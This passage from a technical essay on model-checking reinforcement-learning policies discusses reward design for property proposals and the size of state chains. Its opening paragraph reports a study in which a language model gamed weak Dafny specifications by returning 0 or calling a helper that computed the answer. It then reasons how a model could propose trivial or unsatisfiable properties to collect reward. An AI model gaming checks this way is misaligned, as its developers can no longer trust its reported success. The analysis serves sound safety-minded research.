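A related problem occurs when people supply the specifications, because a model can exploit flaws in them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But one specification only required the result to be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. Others contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the program just called it. Tan found these tricks by inspecting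 outputs for five tasks, so we don't know how much of the increase they explain. After he removed poor specifications and trivial tasks from a larger collection, keeping 1,149 of 2,334, the reward in a new run peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097.

All three studies concern software, but the same incentives would apply to a language model that proposes properties for policies. If it were rewarded for every property the taxi satisfies, it could propose `P>=0 [ F "done" ]`, which every policy satisfies. Rewarding violations instead would encourage properties such as `P>=0.9 [ F "done" ]`, which no policy can satisfy because the highest achievable probability is 0.7361. Delgrange suggests using the verifier's feedback as a training reward, so his loop would need some protection against such proposals.

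A better reward would depend on whether a property separates good policies from bad ones. The developer could keep a set of deliberately flawed policies, such as the parked taxi and one that ignores its fuel gauge, and count how many violate a property that a good policy satisfies. Every flawed policy needs its own chain, so this is only practical for small models. It also rewards only properties that detect faults somebody thought to plant.

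### Better properties do not make the chain smaller

The number of reachable states depends on the environment and the policy, so a better collision property still leaves about three million states on the 12 × 12 grid. An LTL property can even increase the number, because the checker must also track the state of its automaton.

Building the chain can take less work if the builder stops wherever the property's result is already decided, as it did for the bridges. How much less depends on how early that happens, which has little to do with how useful the property is. In a loop, stopping early can also take more time overall, because the next query may need the missing states. On the 11 × 11 grid, building the chain took 3,909 seconds and one check took 314. If other queries took about as long, checking 20 of them on one complete chain would take under three hours, while building a new chain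 for each would take more than 23.

A good property can still indicate which part of the model to check. *Specula* generates separate models for relevant scenarios and reports that they help the model checker explore the state space more effectively. With a trained agent, the builder can start from a suspicious state instead of the initial one. The chain that starts with the taxi back at the rank with two units of fuel has only seven states, compared with 81 for the whole shift, and it proves that the second passenger will never arrive. It does not show how often the taxi gets into that situation. Calculating the figure of 0.1481 requires the part of the chain that leads up to it, which may not fit into memory for a large model.
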